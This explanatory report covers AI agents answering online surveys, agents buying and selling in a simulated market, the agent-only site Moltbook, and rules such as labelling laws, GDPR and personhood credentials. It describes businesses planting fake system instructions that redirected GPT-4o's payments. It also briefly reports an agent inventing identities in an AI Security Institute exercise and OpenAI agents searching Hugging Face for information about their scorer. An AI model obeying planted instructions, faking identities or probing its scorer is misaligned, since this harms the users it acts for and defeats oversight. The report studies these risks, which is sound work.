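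In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. They gave a survey containing 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to paid respondents on seven online platforms. Because the people surveyed in person were known to be human, their results revealed that some of the tests wrongly flagged many humans. Five tests caught agents while almost never flagging people. The best detected typing that was too fast, too even or used too few keystrokes. Others used either reverse shibboleths or instructions in transparent text that only software would read.

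Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. The rate on Prolific was 6%, which is not significantly different. It was 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other platforms. Commercial agents with simple instructions failed every time.

An independent expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that was never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run although the survey paid only $1. Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money. That reasoning doesn't apply to a government or campaign that wants to move a poll, for which $6 a response would be cheap.

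Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's paper and two follow-ups overstate the danger and conflate different risks. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One co-author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter, but the low failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific supports their argument.

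The dispute is partly about what counts as a machine answering. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Some may have been moving their own words around, but many could have been consulting a chatbot. Tests for agents may miss this because a person still types and clicks. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes work by a researcher named Litman, who found an international trade in filling out surveys for money. Apparent bots were often people abroad who spoke little English.

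In all these cases the false answers served whoever was collecting the payment. The platform pays for completed questionnaires as a proxy for honest opinions, and the respondent completes them without giving honest opinions. The researcher's purpose fails, because she wanted to know what people think and some of her data doesn't reflect anyone's opinion.

False answers can also change the findings. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people they had met. After they removed the responses that had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The raw figures made Mechanical Turk workers look unusually tolerant of AI, partly because AI had written some of the responses.

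### Agents that buy and sell

Both parties can have machines read for them at once, as when the tenant's program wrote to her landlord's. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study this. One set of agents shopped on behalf of customers, and another sold on behalf of businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

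A customer might want particular dishes and somewhere with live music. The shopping agent searched for restaurants, wrote to them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

Here P is the price, V is how much the customer values having the whole request met, and F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't. V is set at twice the average price of the dishes, so if a customer's dishes cost $12 on average, V is $24. Paying $10 at a restaurant with live music then gains her $14, while paying $8 at one without it loses her $8. An agent that only looked for low prices would often serve her badly.

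The best agents, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to the highest possible score for serving their customers when they were given the three restaurants that best matched each request. They did worse when they had to run their own searches. Even so, most of the commercial models beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, because the models could ask about things that weren't on the menu.

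When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning), and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

They also tended to accept the first offer they received, taking it between 60% and 100% of the time depending on the model, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a business as replying last, a bigger effect than any difference in quality or price they measured.

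Some agents were easy to fool. The researchers had businesses add deceptive text to their descriptions, including invented awards, rumours of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and fake system instructions to choose that business. The fake instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business, while none of the tricks had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Overall the shopping agents served their users, and their failures look like biases. An agent that takes the first offer from every kind of business doesn't favour any particular one, but businesses would soon notice the pattern. A restaurant owner who learned that agents buy from whoever answers first would gain more by paying for a faster computer server than for a better cook, and customers would gradually get quicker replies and worse food. This would result from each business sensibly pursuing its own interest,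 without any agent having it as a goal.

The researchers attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than conflicting incentives. That is partly because they built a market in which every shopping agent had instructions to do its best for its customer. A real assistant may belong to a company that takes a commission from sellers. Its errors might then favour the sellers who pay, and a customer who saw only the final purchase could not tell whether the bias was accidental or intended.

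### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit that opened in late January 2026, comes closest to machines writing for machines. Only AI agents are supposed to post there. The homepage shown in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) lists more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. If those numbers are right, at least a million of the agents had never started a discussion.

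Many posts were about the agents' own situation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) cites press accounts of agents discussing their tasks, the people they worked for ("my human") and the novelty of being watched. The paper finds that the site resembles a human network in some respects, such as how few steps separate any two accounts. But its overall results suggest that either Moltbook is largely a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour online, without sustained exchange, or agents socialise very differently from people.

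It is hard to tell how much of this people steered. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that there are no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) is more careful, saying that the site's interface limits direct human participation and that agents may operate autonomously. An owner could still tell an agent what to post. The security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed, titled its report *The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control*. Wiz also reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, or roughly 88 each.

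*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists the best-connected accounts with their self-descriptions, which give some idea of what the owners wanted. The most central account promoted a culture magazine, and another near the top was the same magazine's "AI editorial voice". Others helped agents launch cryptocurrency tokens, handled tips or did research on trading. One description read, "I make decisions my human regrets", which is the kind of joke a person would write in a profile, though some readers might take it as a sign that the machine had its own agenda.

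Promotion is an ordinary human purpose, and it explains the prominent accounts well enough. The site also served its founder, since Meta bought it in March 2026, and it entertained the people who came to watch. Of all the text in these cases, the remaining millions of comments are the most likely to have served no one. An agent might have learned something on Moltbook that made it a better assistant, but we can't learn this from a count of comments. We would need to compare how well agents did their owners' work before and after they joined.

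### What machine readers do well

Even so, people might not be better off reading everything themselves. An agent may compare offers badly, but a customer without one often doesn't compare them at all. Few people would telephone thirty restaurants to ask about live music, and the Microsoft agents could do it at almost no cost. The study did not include human shoppers, so it doesn't show whether the agents did better than a patient person. They did better than simple rules that used only what was on the menu, and many of us shop by rules like that.

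Filtering can also protect a human purpose. Zhang and colleagues used software to read responses from people and machines and remove the suspicious ones, which gave a truer picture of what people thought. The filter would also wrongly exclude about 24 of every 1,000 real people. Researchers need that figure to decide whether the filter is worth using, and they could not have known it without the comparison group tested in person.

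Translation is easier to defend than either. Someone who receives a letter in a language she doesn't know can't read it herself, and she still reads the translation and decides what to do. A mistranslation may mislead her, but a strange sentence gives her a reason to ask what the writer meant. When a screening program rejects an applicant, the manager sees nothing that would prompt a similar question.

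Human readers are biased too. Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiment on a Swedish study in which researchers sent employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding and Arabic-sounding names. Many later studies of this kind found that employers discriminate by race, nationality or sex. A program that favours machine prose might still be fairer than the manager it replaces, but it could also reproduce the manager's prejudices and add its own. Laurito and colleagues could not rule out that some of the preference they found came from such prejudices, triggered by signs in the human text of who had written it.

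Whether a machine serves a customer's purposes seems to depend heavily on what she asks for. In the simulated market she named her dishes and her requirements, and anyone could check whether she had got them. The assistants in Laurito and colleagues' experiment only had to recommend one of two products, and the résumé screeners only had to pick the stronger summary. When a person doesn't say what she means by "better", the model uses a standard it acquired in training. Machine readers are therefore likely to be safest on questions with a checkable answer and riskiest on matters of judgement, which busy managers most want to hand over.

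### Measuring the loss

We could tell that human purposes were being lost if decisions stopped depending on what people wanted and started depending on things they didn't care about. The résumé and product experiments tested only the second of these. They varied the style while keeping the substance the same, and the choice often changed. They didn't test changes in substance with the style held fixed, so we don't know how strong the preference for machine prose is compared with the preference for, say, five years of experience.

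Researchers could measure the two on one scale by adding work experience to Ben's self-written résumé until the model chose it as often as Ana's. If one more month is enough, the bias matters only in near ties. If it takes four more years, the employer is hiring on style to a degree that no employer would knowingly accept. Researchers could test a shopping agent the same way, by finding how much cheaper the third offer must be before the agent chooses it over the first.

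The experiment should include human screeners doing the same task. If they also demand several extra years of experience from applicants who write plainly, using software has not lost a purpose that they were serving.

A second measurement would check real decisions. A company could draw a random sample of the messages its software handled and give the originals to the people they were addressed to, without revealing what the software had done, because people tend to go along with a recommendation they have already seen. If the manager would have interviewed someone the software rejected, that counts as a disagreement. About 385 messages would be enough to estimate the disagreement rate to within five percentage points. The company would need to keep the rejected messages and repeat the exercise every year, since a manager who has read only what the software passes on may slowly come to make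 the same choices as the software.

Neither method would reveal that the tenant's boiler was still broken, because her landlord might agree with his software's decision to close her complaint. Someone would have to check the boiler itself. Suppose the software closes 95% of complaints in its first year, and the boilers are working again in 90% of those cases. If five years later it closes 99% and the boilers are working in 60%, the closure rate has risen while the repairs it was meant to measure have become less common. A housing inspector could discover this by visiting a few hundred flats, without reading any of the messages.

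## Whether rules can keep information-gathering tied to human purposes

It is hard to check why a machine gathers information. A job applicant, for example, can't see why an employer's software collects her last wage. Lawmakers have mostly regulated things that are easier to check. Some laws require machines to disclose that they are machines, and others require operators to state what they want personal data for. Web companies are developing ways for visitors to prove that they are people, or at least that they are not part of a swarm of bots, and ways to charge machines for what they read.

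### Labels

Labelling laws differ a good deal in scope. The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), or SB 1001, covers deception meant to win a sale or a vote. The Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, covers chatbots that can keep people company. Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act covers almost any AI system that converses with people.

| Law | When it requires a label | What it leaves out | Applies from | Who can act on a breach |
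|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1001 | Someone uses an online bot to mislead a person about its being a bot, and so deceive them about what it tells them, to bring about a sale or influence a vote | Every other purpose, and platforms that merely host bots | 1 July 2019 | Mainly regulators |
| SB 243 | A reasonable person would take a companion chatbot for human, or the operator knows that the user is a minor | Bots used only for customer service, business operations or technical help, and some game characters and smart speakers | 1 January 2026 | Anyone injured by the breach, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
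| AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with people | Cases where this is obvious, and systems that the law authorises for fighting crime | 2 August 2026 | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

SB 1001 is the only one of the three whose duty depends on the operator's purpose, and it covers few purposes. CyberLover's buyers would have had to disclose that it was a bot when using it to persuade someone to add credit to a phone, but probably not when using it to get her number. Sam, the invented recruiter that asked a warehouse applicant about her last wage, would also be exempt unless a court treated hiring as the purchase of a service. Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots* notes that the law gives individuals no right to sue, although they may try to use the state's unfair competition law. The California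 Legislature's *Bots* (2025), or AB 410, a bill to amend SB 1001, stalled in committee in August 2025.

SB 243 comes closer to covering a chatbot like ELLEgirlBuddy, which told a magazine's teenage readers that it was sixteen. The operator of a modern version would have to tell users it knew to be minors that they were talking to AI, and by default remind them at least every three hours. SB 243 wouldn't stop it from recording every reply and using the record to sell advertising. The operator would have to tell adults they were talking to AI only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. According to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), the law doesn't explain how to apply that test, so companies may prefer to label their chatbots anyway.

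The EU postponed much of the AI Act in 2026, but Article 50's duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine took effect on 2 August as planned. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* explains that the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave only one extension within Article 50. Systems that generate text, images, audio or video and were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks in their output. The EU's AI Office enforces the disclosure duty in place of national authorities in some cases, such as when one company supplies both the underlying model and the chatbot built on it.

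The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the duty strictly, though they don't bind the courts. A provider can treat the machine's nature as obvious only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt about it. A coding tool sold only to professional developers and a character in a single-player game meet this test, but a helpdesk chatbot doesn't, even though most customers know that such chatbots exist. Calling the program an "assistant" or mentioning in the terms and conditions that it is a machine doesn't satisfy the duty. The program must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

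China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 called for a label and reminders to take a break after two hours. It also went further than the Californian and European labelling duties by requiring separate consent before a provider could train models on users' conversations. A label alone does not restrict how a provider later uses those conversations.

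### What a label leaves out

The European duty covers only AI systems that interact with people. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system that only collects data passively does not interact with anyone, so its provider need not disclose it. The guidelines therefore place spam filters, translation tools and the transcription of customer calls for behavioural analysis outside Article 50(1). They also exclude exchanges between machines if the output isn't meant to reach a person, and replies that a program drafts and an employee properly reviews and sends. A customer could therefore be told that she is typing to a chatbot that stores none of her messages, while this duty would not require anyone to tell her that software is analysing her call to a human agent.

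Other parts of the Act narrow this gap. Operators must inform people exposed to systems that recognise emotions, and people about whom high-risk systems help make decisions. The second duty could cover software that ranks job applications, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the rules for high-risk employment systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, Sam has to tell an applicant in the EU that it is a machine, but the Act does not require operators to tell her that a program ranks her letters to the hiring manager.

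Of the guidelines' labelling rules, those for agents come closest to revealing a purpose. An agent that books a table or negotiates a contract should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will meet people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. Sam would have to introduce itself as an AI system acting for a particular warehouse company. The applicant would know which company was asking, but not that it wanted her last wage so it could offer her less, or which other companies would receive her answer.

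A label also doesn't show whether a machine is pursuing a proxy objective or a goal nobody assigned, and the operator may not know either. Labelling also depends on the machine's cooperation, and an agent willing to invent identities, as one did in the AI Security Institute's July exercise, might drop its label. A design that required disclosure might have helped in that exercise, but relying on it would be unwise with agents that sometimes ignore their limits.

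### Stated purposes

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, addresses the questions that a label leaves open. Article 5 requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Organisations must also tell people, normally when collecting the data, what those purposes are and who will receive it. Regulators can fine organisations that break these principles up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

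The regulation applies to what people type into a chatbot as well as what they write on a form. Suppose Sam's employer says it will use an applicant's answers to decide whether she suits the job. If it later wants to use them to set her pay, it has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, what she would reasonably expect, how sensitive the information is, how the new use could affect her and what safeguards exist. If the new use fails this test, it is unlawful unless she consents or a specific law permits it. Even if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the employer has to tell her first.

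This rule conflicts with the habit of keeping conversations in case they become useful. An operator can't satisfy it by naming "future uses" as the purpose, because that isn't specific. Companies can still state several purposes at once, and the regulation treats later use for research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. Improving a product is a real purpose, but a conversation about a divorce and one about a spreadsheet could both serve it, so a user who is told this purpose learns little about what will happen to either.

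The GDPR also requires the operator to be able to show that it has kept to the purpose. Much of the evidence is documents the operator has written, such as its record of what data it holds and why. These show what the operator intended, but by themselves they can't establish how the software used an applicant's answer, particularly if the operator doesn't know.

An auditor with access to the system could test this. Suppose the employer claims to use applicants' answers only to judge suitability and arrange shifts. The auditor submits 200 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one applicant in each pair earned £13 an hour in her last job and the other £16. If the software offers the applicants who earned £13 an average of £13.40 and those who earned £16 an average of £15.10, past wages are affecting pay, whatever is in the employer's records.

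The audit would show that the software used the information, but not who wanted it to. A manager may have asked for low offers. Or the developers may have trained the program to fill vacancies cheaply, and it may have learned that people on low wages accept less. The law can hold the employer responsible in both cases, which gives the employer a reason to investigate its proxy objectives. An unassigned goal is harder to catch, because the auditor has to guess what goal the system might have before designing pairs that would reveal it. OpenAI clearly meant its agents to practise security tasks, but they still searched Hugging Face for information about a scorer.

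### Proving that someone is a person

Labelling rules require operators to disclose that their machines are machines, and dishonest operators will ignore them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a way for people to prove that they are people without revealing who they are. The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems can't yet turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

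A credential of this kind could work as follows:

1. A woman shows an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. She might bring a passport or attend in person.
2. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones and never sees the secret key.
3. When a website asks for proof, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. It proves that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list, but not which one.
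4. Her phone also gives the website a pseudonym. If k is her secret key and w is the website's name, the pseudonym can be F(k, w), where F is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse.

Her pseudonym is the same whenever she visits that website, so she can't open a hundred accounts there or simply return after a ban. It is different on every other website, so two sites can't tell that they have the same visitor by comparing records. The issuer can't track her across websites either, even with the websites' help.

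This would make it much harder for an operator to run many fake people at once. The AI Security Institute's agent could not have created several supporters on a site that allowed one account per person. The Zurich researchers would have needed 34 people for their 34 Reddit accounts, but a university could probably have found that many. A credential also shows only that a person enrolled and that someone now has the key. A person who has logged in can still let a program write everything.

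Adler and colleagues themselves discuss most of the objections to the proposal. Some people have no passport or smartphone, or have good reason to stay off their government's registers. If websites required a credential, these people would lose access to much of public life, and the harm would grow as more websites adopted the scheme.

People might also sell or rent out their credentials. Workers abroad already fill in surveys for small payments, and some would presumably lend their credentials for a few dollars. At $5 each, an operator might pay $5,000 for 1,000 accounts, which would deter a petty fraudster but not a government. Issuers could make credentials expire or require a fingerprint for each use, though these measures make the system more intrusive for everyone.

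The issuer's power is the most difficult problem. An office that decides who counts as a person online could refuse a dissident or cancel a critic's credential. Having several issuers would reduce this power, because people turned away by one could go to another, but it would also let a person collect several credentials. If five issuers each allowed one credential per person, a person could have at most five accounts on a site, which is worse than one but much better than thousands.

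### Private Access Control Tokens

On 22 June 2026 Cloudflare announced a related scheme, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with the major browser makers Mozilla, Google and Microsoft and the shopping platform Shopify. Its press release describes tokens that show "a human is in the loop". Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) describes a design in which the tokens show only that a visitor has stayed below a limit on how much it may use a site.

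Mozilla reasons that bots do most of their damage by acting on a scale no person could match. A website therefore doesn't need to know who its visitors are, or even whether they are human, if it can limit how much each one does. Limits fail when an attacker can freely create new identities, so the scheme ties each identity to something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a phone number.

Suppose a man subscribes to a VPN, a service that hides his internet address. Websites often block VPN users because they can't tell them apart from bots. With PACT, the VPN company could act as an Anchor and give his browser a batch of tokens called Endorsements. When he visits a newspaper's website, his browser exchanges one for a Credential from the newspaper's Moderator, which sets the limits and may be the newspaper itself. The Moderator learns that some Anchor it trusts has vouched for him, but not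 which one.

The Credential contains a hidden balance. As a visitor reads the site, the Moderator can raise the balance if the visitor behaves well or lower it if he seems to be abusing the site. The Moderator can't see the balance or link one visit to the next. If the visitor has no suitable Endorsement, the site can fall back on a CAPTCHA or a login, as it would today.

The limits would mostly affect bulk collection. Suppose a newspaper allows 100 pages a day per Credential, and each Credential requires a $5 monthly subscription. Someone who wants a million pages a day would need 10,000 Credentials, at $50,000 a month. Someone looking up one journalist's habits needs perhaps fifty pages, which is under the limit. PACT could restrain a company gathering text to train a model, but it would do little about an agent researching a maintainer whose approval it needs.

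The protection is also only as strong as the trusted Anchor whose Endorsements cost the least to get. Because the Moderator can't see who vouched for a visitor, it has to give every newcomer the same starting allowance. If one trusted Anchor hands out Endorsements for free accounts that cost five cents each to create, the same 10,000 Credentials could cost $500. Mozilla proposes that browsers send encrypted reports, which software could combine to show how much abuse comes through each Anchor without identifying any visitor.

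Mozilla has long worried about gatekeepers. Google abandoned a plan in 2023 that would have let websites check which software and device a visitor was using, and Apple's tokens depend on its control of the device. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* argues that any site should be able to vouch for users, with other sites deciding whom to trust. The blog post *The open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) criticizes the proposal as another way to concentrate trust in a few organizations. The concern is reasonable even if the cryptography works, because busy website owners may accept only a few famous Anchors and let the company that already filters their traffic choose the Moderator. Mozilla acknowledges both risks.

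PACT was not ready to use when its developers announced it. After a workshop in May, Schlesinger (2026) of Google described a candidate architecture and a plan to seek wider feedback at a Vienna meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. In its post, Mozilla calls for thorough analysis of the system's privacy and security.

### Agents that identify themselves, and crawlers that pay

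Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s PACT Is Not Live Yet* objects that the scheme doesn't cover agents that act with no person behind them. That is fair if PACT is meant to prove that a human is involved. Mozilla's design does provide for agents, though. An agent can carry its user's Credential, so that the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. Or the company that runs the agent can act as an Anchor and vouch for it, and each site can decide whether to trust that company.

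Neither method shows the site whose agent it is, because PACT hides the user and the Anchor. Other schemes reveal the operator. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the EU's planned digital identity wallets could hold an electronic statement of what an agent is and what its user has authorised it to do. Engineers are drafting a standard called Web Bot Auth, under which an operator publishes a public key and its bots sign their requests with the matching private key. A website could then check that a bot claiming to come from OpenAI really does, which it can't do reliably from the name the bot gives.

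Better identification is useful partly because websites misidentify both people and bots. The Russian news report *Теория «мёртвого интернета» перестаёт быть теорией. Боты стали главным источником веб-трафика* (Darth Sahara, 2026) cites estimates that detection systems mistake 7% to 15% of ordinary users for bots and miss some AI agents.

Once a website can recognise a crawler, it can also charge it. Cloudflare began testing this in July 2025. When a crawler asks for a page, the server can reply with a "payment required" code and a price. The crawler gets the page only if it repeats the request and agrees to pay. Publishers can also let particular crawlers in free or block them. Darth Sahara reports that from September 2026 AI crawlers would have to pay publishers or lose access. That claim is second-hand and goes further than the 2025 scheme, which left the decision to each publisher.

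Charging for information has an advantage over rules about purposes, because it works even when nobody knows the purpose. Good's theorem is about free information, so it doesn't imply that a machine should collect everything once information has a price. A high enough price would have stopped the program in the earlier example from questioning the official, whether the answer was meant to serve its operator, a score or a goal nobody gave it.

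Charging for information restrains a machine only if the machine treats the money as a loss. An agent spending its operator's budget may not, unless the operator has set a limit or trained it to economise. Charges also favour wealthy gatherers, whatever their intentions. A large AI company can pay for millions of pages that a university archive can't afford. People who confide in a chatbot receive none of the money, because they give it their words directly.

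### What supporters of each view would ask for

Someone who thinks machines gather information for whoever runs them would mainly want enforceable purpose rules, labels that name the operator, and auditors who can test the software. Someone who expects machines to pursue goals of their own would trust statements of purpose less, because no operator would have written those goals down. They would want limits that work whatever the machine's goals are, such as narrow access to email and accounts, full records of its actions, tests before release, and a reliable way to stop it.

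Someone who fears that machines increasingly communicate with each other would want a person kept at each end of the exchange. They might ask for a right to have a person read a complaint, and for websites to block machines that aren't reading on anyone's behalf. All three could support requiring agents to name their operators, though the third would also want evidence that a person is involved.

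The demands conflict over whether to keep records. Investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had kept detailed records of what its agents did and how they reasoned. An office assistant's records would also contain years of employees' private messages. Deleting the records promptly would protect employees from new uses of their words, but a goal that is visible only across many tasks could then go unnoticed. Sealing the records and opening them only for safety investigations would be a sensible compromise, provided someone besides the operator can also open them.

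The conflict with anonymity is harder to resolve. A regulator has to know who an operator is to hold it to its purpose, while PACT and personhood credentials work by hiding as much as possible about the visitor. Companies' agents could be made to identify themselves while people stay anonymous, but an agent may also act for a private person, and naming her would reveal what she reads and buys. A shop could reasonably ask an agent to prove that somebody is accountable for it without asking who. But if the agent did serious harm, the police would want the name, and a system that can produce a name on request is not fully private.

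People who hold the first and third views also disagree about machine readers. Blocking these readers would bring some humans back to websites, but it would shut out a blind man whose agent reads pages aloud and a customer whose agent compares thirty restaurants. If such agents carried a user's Credential, they would be let in at a human pace. Someone who holds the first view should be content with that, because the agent is serving the person who sent it, but someone who holds the third may not be, because the restaurant would still be writing its menu for software.
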